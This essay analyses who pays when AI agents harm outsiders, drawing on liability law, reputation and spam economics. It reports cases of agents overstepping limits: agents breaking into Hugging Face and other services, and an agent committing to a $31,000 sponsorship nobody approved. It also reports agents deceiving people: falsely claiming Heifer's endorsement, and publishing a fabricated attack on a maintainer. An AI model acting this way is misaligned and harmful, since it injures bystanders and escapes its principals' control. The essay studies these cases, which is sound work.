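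A principal deciding how much to spend on precautions, though, has to consider every possible incident, including those that nobody hears about. If only one such break-in in five became public, and the other four cost the principal nothing, a 250% share in the public cases would average out at 50%. OpenAI's record suggests that this is a real concern. The non-profit's complaint also lists an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a package registry, which happened in May but came to light only after the Hugging Face incident in July. Until then, it could not have damaged OpenAI's goodwill.

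### Who can make a principal pay this way

Victims draw much more attention when they are named and have a security team. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its agents had also got into four other services during the Hugging Face incident. It did not name them, and they have drawn far less attention than Hugging Face, although the principal and the agents were the same. Reporters can interview Delangue of Hugging Face, but they will find it hard to write much about an unnamed service whose losses are unknown.

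Famous principals are also more likely to suffer losses outside court. Fifteen attorneys general are unlikely to write to a two-person company whose agent broke into a supplier's server. But fame does not guarantee severe treatment. At the end of July, Novak saw no sign of a criminal investigation, and suspected that a random teenager who had done the same thing would have fared much worse. A large company attracts more scrutiny, but it can also afford better lawyers, and Delangue's answer to CNN suggests that its size can discourage victims from suing.

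Publicity depends on disclosure, which the law often leaves to the company responsible. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but KQED found that the law did not cover this incident. It applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. KQED also noted that no rule requires AI developers to tell the public when a model escapes. When that article appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such failures, though others may have had failures they did not disclose.

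This could penalize developers for honesty. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's admission, found three break-ins and published them, and now faces the Commission's questions alongside OpenAI. A developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose and would face no questions. However, Forlini reports that many people praised OpenAI for its openness, and Delangue commended its help with the investigation. OpenAI also had less to lose by confessing because Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and might have identified OpenAI anyway.

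Most principals will never make the news, and for them the strongest pressure outside the law is usually the wish to keep doing business with someone. Suppose a shop expects to earn $200 a month from a supplier for another year, or $2,400 in total, and its agent could gain an extra $1,000 now by treating the supplier badly. If the supplier would leave on finding out, the shop does better by treating it well whenever the chance of discovery is above about 42%, because 42% of $2,400 is roughly $1,000. With only four months of business left, the shop has just $800 to lose and would profit from the bad treatment even if the supplier were certain to find out, while in a one-off deal it has no future profit to lose.

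That calculation leaves out the supplier's own loss. If the supplier would leave either way, the shop has no more reason to avoid costing it $10,000 than $1,000. A supplier that depends on the shop for most of its sales may complain but stay, in which case the shop has little to fear.

A principal can benefit from a long relationship with the victim, because a partner may forgive something that a stranger would take to court. Hugging Face's Delangue said that OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack, and he wanted collaboration more than a fight. That goodwill made it easier for him to ask for $100 million of computing power over the phone or in an interview, but it also gave him a reason not to insist.

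Bystanders cannot use this kind of pressure. The stranger on the gym's waitlist, for example, had no business with Bird to withdraw. A small or anonymous principal also has little to fear from publicity, since someone who deals under a disposable account can open another when the first gets a bad reputation. But in a small town or a small industry, customers talk to each other, so even a modest business whose owner trades under their own name may have a reputation worth protecting.

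Sometimes the provider gets the bad publicity instead. More readers of the gym story will probably remember that the agent was OpenClaw running on Claude than will remember Bird's name. A well-known provider may have more reason than its small customers to prevent such incidents, because one customer's agent can embarrass it in front of all the others. The provider can make its models refuse such actions whatever the customer wants. But its reputation suffers only from incidents that people hear about, and Bird's became public because he wrote about it himself.

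## When an injured outsider can make the principal pay in law

Outsiders can still sue even if they have no business to withdraw and no press attention. To win, they usually have to show that the agent's act counts as the principal's act, that the principal was at fault, and that the law compensates the kind of loss they suffered. They also have to find the principal, who must be able to pay. Failing on any one of these points can defeat the claim. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules about employees, products and trespass.

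### Whether the agent's act counts as the principal's

When one person acts for another, American judges often turn to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its authority, and for wrongs that the principal later ratifies, or knowingly approves. Authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who has up to $100 to send a document overnight. The assistant may choose the courier, but an assistant who spent $150 would exceed that authority and owe the extra $50. Software has no money, so someone else would have to pay the extra.

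Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It usually does not cover wrongs by independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do a job, or by employees who have gone off on private business, which courts call a "frolic".

AI agents fit these categories badly, because principals typically set a goal and leave the method to the software. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares this to hiring a contractor. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a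 general request like Heyneman's does not authorize a five-figure payment. Responsibility may then lie with whoever supplied an agent with no spending limit, unless the user knowingly gave it that power.

If courts applied this reasoning to injured outsiders, providers would bear more of the harm and principals less. A provider could recover its losses by raising prices, but careful customers would pay the same increase as reckless ones.

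Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sees a further danger in copying the law of human agents. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so principals could avoid liability by not supervising their software. Kolt finds more promise in a *Restatement* rule that makes principals liable for their own negligence in choosing, supervising or controlling an agent. Under a rule like that, Andrew Bird could not defend himself just by saying that he never told his agent to remove anyone from the gym's waitlist, because the stranger could argue that a careful person would have limited what the agent could do.

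Judges can also avoid the comparison with human agents by treating the software as part of the principal's own business. A British Columbia tribunal did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim brought by Jake Moffatt, who had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had suggested that passengers could buy a ticket first and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused the refund. It also denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer, which the tribunal took as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, but probably few would let a company deny responsibility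 for its own website.

The Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, reasoned similarly in August 2026. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that Amazon was unlikely to win this claim. It treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who "accessed" Amazon, because the user's own browser sent the requests. The ruling therefore attributes the agent's act to its principal, the user, and not to the provider. The court might have ruled differently if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly.

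McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the Ninth Circuit's decision is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. Commenting on the post, law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce seats. He asks whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers.

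The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that under English law an AI system is not a legal person and nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that careless users will probably still be liable for harm they could have foreseen, and that employers are liable for staff who use AI negligently. But if a salesperson at a well-run firm cheats a supplier, the firm has to pay because its employee did wrong at work. If the firm's equally well-supervised software misleads the supplier in the same way, the supplier has to show that the firm itself was at fault or had adopted the software's statements as its own. Replacing staff with agents could therefore reduce what a firm pays for the same conduct. Kolt cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue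 that nobody should get a lighter duty of care this way.

Outsiders may also be able to sue the provider. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through screening software made by Workday and got none of them, often being rejected within minutes. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead. Federal anti-discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", and she ruled that Workday the company, not its software, could count as one because its customers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants.

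Workday's customers cannot see how its software reaches decisions, which makes it harder to argue that they control the software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) replies that customers can still cancel the contract, change the settings or overrule a rejection, and that a right of control counts even when nobody uses it. Mobley has not yet proved discrimination, and the law firm Duane Morris notes that the latest decision, in June 2026, was again on a motion to dismiss. The agency ruling also depends on the wording of employment statutes, which would not protect a stranger on a gym's waitlist.

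Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm. Yao notes that the law does not settle how users and developers should share responsibility.

### Whether anyone was at fault

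Most claims for accidental harm require negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's test, under which defendants are negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

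Suppose a freelance programmer's agent publishes updates to a code library that controls 3D printers. Each year there is a 5% chance that a faulty update will ruin $200,000 worth of other people's printers. Reviewing the updates by hand would cost the programmer $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected annual harm from $10,000 to $2,000. Skipping the review is negligent because spending $3,000 would prevent $8,000 in expected harm to others. If the programmer does the review and a faulty update still gets through, the programmer owes the printers' owners $200,000 under strict liability but nothing under negligence.

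So under negligence, the printers' owners bear the remaining $2,000 a year of expected harm. That may be tolerable for one library. But agents make it easier to publish more, and a programmer who used them to publish ten such libraries, all carefully reviewed, would expose other people to $20,000 a year of expected harm. Negligence law would give the programmer no reason to publish fewer.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that, under current law, judges who think AI benefits society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what careful practice looks like. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better controls, as it has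 in computer security. The UK taskforce reached a similar conclusion about English law, where strict liability is mostly confined to defective physical products.

Fault is also hard to judge when nobody chose the harmful act. In February 2026 the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly set it up to find bugs, contribute fixes and blog about its work, had given it few instructions, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao thinks the operator's liability should depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A supplier that let the agent publish such posts without review might bear more of the blame.

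Victims must then prove that the carelessness caused their loss. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, says this is hard because even a well-made AI system makes mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases, in which courts multiply the patient's loss by the chance that proper treatment would have prevented it. If the person at the head of the gym's waitlist had a 60% chance of getting into a $30 class, their loss under this rule would be $18.

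An injured outsider can sometimes prove fault from the circumstances alone. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining its software. The case of an agent that deletes a stranger's booking seems similar, but constant price checking is different because a court would first have to decide how much checking is too much.

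### Losses that the law does not compensate

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Courts usually refuse to compensate pure economic loss, which is lost money without any injury or property damage. Judges fear that a single accident could otherwise lead to an almost endless number of claims. After a gas leak near Los Angeles began in 2015 and thousands of residents moved out, local businesses sued the gas company for their lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019.

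Much of the harm from aggressive agents is pure economic loss, such as a lost booking, a worse price or a higher hosting bill. The usual limits on recovering such losses have exceptions for people who relied on a careless false statement, as Moffatt did, and for victims of fraud. The most useful exception is a contract, because someone who has one can usually claim a financial loss without proving negligence. Ropes & Gray describe LinkedIn's contract claim against hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not unauthorized access under the hacking law, but hiQ had also broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against it.

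Counterparties are therefore much better protected than bystanders. The stranger on the waitlist presumably had a contract with the gym but not with Bird.

Many claims are also too small to bring. Moffatt recovered a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has an online tribunal for small disputes that people can use without a lawyer. Combining claims can help when there are enough of them. In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. But the 300 shops whose hosting bills each rise by $5 a month because of a retailer's agent lose only $18,000 a year in total. A lawyer taking a third of that would get $6,000, which would not cover the cost of a contested lawsuit.

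Even a large company may have no claim if it loses only its employees' time. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over nearly two years. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, in this case its computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that he was not liable, because the messages had neither damaged the computers nor stopped them from working properly. Intel's employees had spent time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the majority did not count this as an injury to the computers. If Hamidi had sent enough messages to slow the system down, the result could have been different.

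The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoids some of these problems, since it lets victims sue over purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. But they generally must have lost at least $5,000 in a year. A shop that loses $60 a year falls far short, while a hosting platform that bears the whole $18,000 might qualify. The platform would still struggle to win if the agent had only read public pages, as hiQ's software did.

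The Act also applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission. A principal who asks for a place in a class has not necessarily intended to break into anything, and the Ninth Circuit has held that the agent is not a person who could do so. At the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. The court decided the case on other grounds. Until a court answers that question, an agent's break-in may violate the statute only if its principal wanted it or knew it was happening.

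### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Victims have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused their harm, but they don't have to prove negligence. Judges can order manufacturers to hand over evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

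The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody used professionally. Only individuals can claim. A family could seek compensation if a defective home agent overheated the boiler and started a fire, or wiped their photographs.

Under the directive, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a claim by themselves. So it gives no claim to a stranger who loses a place in a class, a supplier who accepts a bad price because of a bluff, or a maintainer who spends an afternoon answering junk messages. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which may exempt some volunteer-run agent projects.

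When a claim under the directive succeeds, the manufacturer pays. A principal who only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, so the directive mostly encourages providers to build safer agents and does little to encourage principals to use them with more restraint.

### Finding the principal

Victims cannot sue a principal they cannot identify, and an affected business may not know it is dealing with an agent. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through a line of text that a browser sends with each request. Perplexity declined to include such a line. Amazon alleged that it could not tell the activity of Perplexity's assistant from a human customer's. It would still have known whose account the assistant was using.

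Harm is harder to trace to a principal when agents pass work to each other. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that authorized the connection.

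Arbel and colleagues add that people who use agents have some reason to keep their agents' acts hard to trace, even if they mean no harm, because any act might lead to a lawsuit. Businesses that want to be found, such as an airline selling tickets, are an exception.

Software can make tracing easier as well as harder. Kolt points out that agents can keep far more detailed records of what they do than people can, and discusses proposals to give each agent an identifier. But a detailed log does not help a victim who doesn't know whose log to ask for. Even if the victim identifies the principal, a lawsuit may be impractical because the principal may live in a country where the victim cannot easily sue or collect damages.

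### Principals who cannot pay

A person who cannot pay a court's award in full is "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people may take too little care, because they cannot lose more than they own.

Suppose the programmer with the 3D printer library owns only $20,000. If $200,000 worth of printers fail, their owners can recover at most 10% of their loss. Under strict liability, the programmer expects to pay $1,000 a year without the review (5% of $20,000) and $200 with it. A programmer who cares only about money would not spend $3,000 on the review to save $800, even though it would save other people $8,000. A negligence rule would not change that decision, since the review would then save the programmer only $1,000.

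The two rules give different results for a programmer who owns $70,000. Under strict liability, the review would cut the expected payment from $3,500 to $700, a saving of $2,800, which is still less than the $3,000 review. Under negligence, a programmer who does the review owes nothing, so it would save the full $3,500. One advantage of negligence over strict liability is that even fairly poor principals can have enough reason to take care, because careful people escape liability altogether.

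Even a rich principal can make itself judgment-proof by running the agent through a company that owns almost nothing, since a company's owners are generally not liable for its debts. OpenAI could not credibly claim to be too poor to pay Hugging Face, but most principals have less money than OpenAI.

### Whether existing law can cope

Herbosch thinks existing law can largely deal with harm caused by AI agents. On this view, today's agents resemble ordinary products, and their developers are usually best placed to make them safer and can spread the cost through their prices. Users should be liable when they know the risks and go ahead anyway. Herbosch accepts that some rules need adjusting, but argues that scholars too often treat new technology as unprecedented and overlook how well older rules have adapted. The UK taskforce agrees that English law needs no separate system for AI.

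Arbel and colleagues disagree because they do not think making humans liable will be enough. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, who could simply have not done it, rather than relying on Walmart to watch everyone. Likewise, even a careful principal cannot predict or check every decision an agent makes without defeating the purpose of having one. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to be able to penalize agents directly, which it currently cannot do. Kolt sees a difficulty in this, since the threat of losing money or going to prison does not by default deter an agent. Kolt also questions whether it makes sense to limit liability to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable.

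The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Herbosch accepts that victims will struggle to prove negligence and causation, which weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Herbosch also accepts that more capable agents may warrant more fundamental reform.

Herbosch and the taskforce have the better case for injuries and property damage, where courts have long experience of deciding who should pay. They are less convincing about the losses that aggressive agents typically cause. Burges Salmon notes that the taskforce's statement concentrates on unintended harm and excludes competition claims, data protection and the economic torts, which deal with deliberate damage to someone's business. A principal who tells an agent to win by any means may cause that kind of damage. The rules that leave small financial losses with the victim are also much older than AI, and courts could easily apply them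 to agents, which would still leave the stranger on the waitlist with nothing.

### Which losses an outsider can recover

The prospects in this table assume that the outsider has found the principal and that the principal can pay. They are rough judgments based mainly on American and English law, and a particular contract or statute could change them.

| Harm to the outsider | Most promising claim | Main obstacle | Prospects |
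|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or damaged property | Negligence, or in the EU a product claim against the provider | Proving fault or a defect | Good |
| Money lost by relying on an agent's false statement | Misrepresentation or breach of contract | Proving reliance, and the size of the claim | Good for larger sums |
| Unfair rejection of job applicants | Discrimination claim against the employer, and perhaps the vendor | Proving a pattern | Fair, especially for a group |
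| Large costs from breaking a website's terms | Breach of contract | Showing that the principal agreed to the terms | Fair |
| Break-in to a protected computer system | Computer-crime statute or trespass | Showing that a person intended the access | Uncertain |
| Slightly higher hosting costs for many small sites | Breach of contract or trespass | Cost of suing | Poor |
| Time spent on unwanted messages | Trespass, if the messages impair the computer | Usually no damage to the computer | Poor |
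| Lost place in a queue | Negligence | Pure economic loss, and no contract with the principal | Very poor |
| Sales lost to a cheaper competitor | None | Competition on price is lawful | None |

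## Judging unsolicited messages and other claims on people's attention

The law seldom compensates anyone for time spent on unwanted messages. Intel, for example, sued Ken Hamidi over his emails and lost. Researchers have measured both what email spam costs and what it earns, so it is easier here than for most harms to judge whether the sender bears the cost in some other way.

### What spam cost and what it earned

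Spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, according to Rao and Reiley (2012) in *The Economics of Spam*. They estimated that spammers and the merchants who used them took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. This ratio of cost to revenue, which they call the externality ratio, is 0.1 to 0.3 for driving and 7 to 30 for car theft.

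The ratio for spam was probably even higher, because the cost is for one country but the revenue is worldwide, and because revenue is more than profit. Other writers often put the cost at $50 billion, which would make the ratio 250.

These ratios show how much of the harm the people causing it would have to bear for each activity to become unprofitable. At a ratio of 100, bearing just 1% of the harm would have wiped out the spammers' revenue. They stayed in business, so their share must have been lower on average. For car thieves, the break-even share is between 3% and 14%. Drivers could bear all the harm they cause and still benefit overall.

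Spammers could survive on tiny returns because sending cost them almost nothing. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, in the spring of 2008 to measure how many emails led to a purchase. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy produced 28 sales, or one for every 12 million emails. Those sales would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers could see only about 1.5% of the network, and they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran all year. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

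In *The Economics of Spam*, a blog post about the study, Schneier (2008) compared this with paper junk mail. An advertiser who spends a dollar on each letter needs a reasonable number of replies, but one who spends almost nothing on each email can get by with one sale in ten million. Recipients still lose time on each email they delete. Suppose only one in a hundred Storm emails reached an inbox, and each of those took three seconds to delete. At $20 an hour, the lost time would have been worth about $58,000, or 21 times the revenue.

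These figures are out of date because mail providers and spammers have both changed their methods. No comparable measurement for AI agents appears to exist, and the ratio could be higher or lower. An agent can write a different message to every recipient, which may produce more sales per email, but people also take longer to recognize a personal-looking message as junk.

### Agents that email strangers

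AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them real-world goals. In autumn 2025, these goals included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

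The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and two of its staff separately turned the agents down. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool, and eventually that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Heifer lost the time it took to write two replies, and the agents also credited it with an endorsement it had refused to give, in emails it may never have seen.

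At Christmas, Claude Opus 4.5 was running as an agent with the goal of doing random acts of kindness. It found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change and sent him a long thank-you note. Pike posted the note online and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced the incident through the records of the project running the agent and found that it had thanked two other famous programmers the same morning.

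Sage learned something about how well agents handle real tasks, as it had wanted to, but it also got some bad publicity and had to tell its agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, thought the emails had wasted very little time, but said that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. He conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first began writing to charities. The agents sent dozens of misleading emails to charities and journalists, but the team changed the instructions only after one of them sent a polite email to a celebrated programmer. That email carried the name of the Claude model, and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

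Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026) reproduces two emails he had received. The sender of one described itself as an agent whose operator had given it a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that money into $10. It had tried to open accounts on many websites and wrote to tell Schneier which defenses had stopped it. The other email was about websites that hide instructions in their signup forms to catch AI applicants. Its sender had queried 497 sites to find them. Schneier accepts that a person could be posing as an agent, but he thinks both emails read like AI.

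The first operator stood to gain $5.25, besides whatever the experiment taught them. If Schneier's time is worth $100 an hour, three minutes spent reading the email was worth $5, so one recipient lost about as much as the operator could hope to make. Schneier did get a blog post out of it. Neither operator seems to have paid anything, and both got their web addresses onto a widely read blog.

### Bug reports that somebody has to check

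Schneier could have deleted both emails unread, but the people who maintain open-source software, many of them unpaid, have to read reports of security flaws because any report might be true. One of the programs affected is curl, a tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, believes it has about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices.

Until January 2026, curl paid rewards to people who found security flaws. AI made it easy to write reports that looked convincing but were wrong. In January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. LWN describes how Stenberg tried to discipline the senders. He made them declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new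 account the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but curl eventually stopped paying rewards.

By the spring the false reports had almost disappeared, perhaps because they no longer earned any money and perhaps because the models had improved, but a larger number of accurate reports replaced them. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. People who work on Firefox, Git, Python and the Linux kernel told him they were seeing the same thing. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on them, and that his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

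Only some of this work counts as external harm. Stenberg estimates that AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used one to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Everyone who uses curl benefits when the team fixes such a flaw, and that benefit may well outweigh the time the maintainers spend.

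The baseline is what a careful human reporter would do. Stenberg advises reporters to check the documentation first, explain the problem in a few sentences, and include a way to reproduce it. Someone who has found several problems should ask how the team would like to receive them. The external harm is the extra work caused by reports that fall short of this baseline. Stenberg says that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines, repeat themselves, and often concern combinations of settings that nobody would use. About 43% of the reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs that their senders had presented as vulnerabilities. Another 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, which suggests that about two reports in five identified no problem at all.

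Most senders hope for public credit and lose little by pursuing it. After curl decided that a bug was too unlikely to cause harm to belong in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, the person who had reported it appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl three times between February and June 2026 to explain its decision, then agreed with it. The person who appealed seems to have lost nothing by doing so.

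A sender who wants to keep working with the project has more to lose. In November Anthropic's scanning service emailed curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. One of the rejected reports included advice that would have created the flaw it described. Curl had signed up for the service, so these reports were solicited, but it is free to leave. Stenberg has said that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

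### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, whose dispute with an agent came up earlier as a problem for negligence law, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project had received so much poor AI-written code that it required a human who understood each change to vouch for it. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, and Willison notes that it had picked a task the project had labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh rejected its submission as a matter of routine.

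The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worries that an employer's software might one day find the post and treat it as true. He spent hours that day writing a reply. He was better prepared than most people because he knew how such agents worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet.

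The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". They had taken sensible precautions to protect themselves. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's data, and it switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator did much less to protect other people. When someone commented on the agent's work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

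Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Which of these is true matters for blame but makes little difference to the returned share, because the person responsible is anonymous in all three cases. The operator's only reported loss is the use of the agent's account.

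Soon afterwards, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair that included quotations from Shambaugh made up by an AI tool. The site withdrew the article, its reporter apologized, and readers left more than 1,300 comments on the site's statement about it. Shambaugh sees this as reputation working properly. Both the agent and the site had published falsehoods about him, but only the site had a reputation that readers could damage in response.

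### The four factors for unwanted messages

People notice most of the harm from unwanted messages. The exceptions are mostly people whom the messages mention, such as the staff at Heifer.

Whether recipients can trace a message to its sender depends on what the sender wants. A message that sells something has to tell people where to buy it. AI Village also put its name on its emails. But a bug reporter can use a pseudonym, and Shambaugh could not find out whose computer the agent MJ Rathbun was running on. The agent that wrote to Schneier about its $4.75 also reported that websites turned it away whether or not it said it was an AI. If that is typical, operators have little reason to label their agents honestly.

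Very few people complain about an unsolicited message, since that takes minutes and they can delete it in seconds. Those who do complain can rarely recover anything, because their lost time can't be returned. None of the senders described here is known to have compensated a recipient.

Suppose a small company sells scheduling software. A careful salesperson would write to 200 likely customers, but the company's agent writes to 20,000 more people and compliments each on something in their public profile. Half of these emails get past the filters, and each recipient takes 30 seconds to recognize the sales pitch. At $30 an hour, the recipients lose $2,500 worth of time. The company makes five extra sales at a profit of $60 each and spends $100 on running the agent, so it gains $200. Restraint would be more profitable only if the company itself bore a cost equal to more than 8% of the recipients'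 loss.

If recipients notice 90% of the harm, trace 80% of that to the company, pursue 2% of what they trace, and recover half of what they pursue, the returned share is 0.72%, which costs the company $18. With the other factors unchanged, the company would have a reason to stop only if recipients pursued more than a fifth of the harm they traced, and few people would pursue a loss of 30 seconds.

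### Whether filters and complaints are enough

Recipients can quickly punish a sender by marking the message as spam. If enough of them do, mail providers may start blocking everything the company sends, including invoices and replies to customers. If this cost the company $2,000, a 10% chance of it would offset the $200 gain. A company that sends sales emails from its main address therefore has a good reason to be careful.

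But a company can buy a separate web address for $15, use it only for these emails, and abandon it when providers block it. Even if blocking were certain, the company would be $185 ahead. Complaints therefore restrain senders who want to keep the identity they use. They changed AI Village's behavior because Sage wants people to think well of its research. They had much less effect on the senders of false reports to curl, who could open new accounts.

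Filters also make aggression less profitable by stopping messages before anyone reads them. If a better filter stopped two thirds of the company's emails that now get through, the extra profit would fall to $100, the cost of running the agent, and the campaign would be pointless. But if cheaper models cut that cost to $10, the filter would have to stop almost 97% of the emails that now get through. As long as nobody charges for each message, filters will have to stop a larger share of messages as agents get cheaper. Rao and Reiley also warn that spammers adapt to whatever people do to stop them.

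The people who receive the messages pay for most of this protection. Rao and Reiley note that spam would have cost far more than $20 billion if firms had not invested in technology to block it. Spending on filters is therefore partly a cost of spam, and the sender may not have paid any of it even when the inbox is clean. The obstacles that stopped the agent with $4.75 included picture puzzles, minimum ages for accounts, and delays before payments clear. Websites have to run these systems, and ordinary visitors have to put up with them.

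A filter is least useful when a message might be important. Stenberg's critics tell him to ignore anything written by AI, but he replies that ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users exposed. The project has instead had to limit when and how people can report flaws. In July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports. This worked surprisingly well, since only one person seems to have emailed Stenberg anyway, and the maintainers came back rested. But a serious flaw found that month might have had to wait. Paying customers kept their support during the break, so a company worried about this could have bought a contract, but none did.

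The reports soon became overwhelming again. Since 26 October curl has handled all but the most serious flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Some of the harm from careless reporting has therefore shifted from curl's maintainers to its users, and the people who send the reports still bear none of it.

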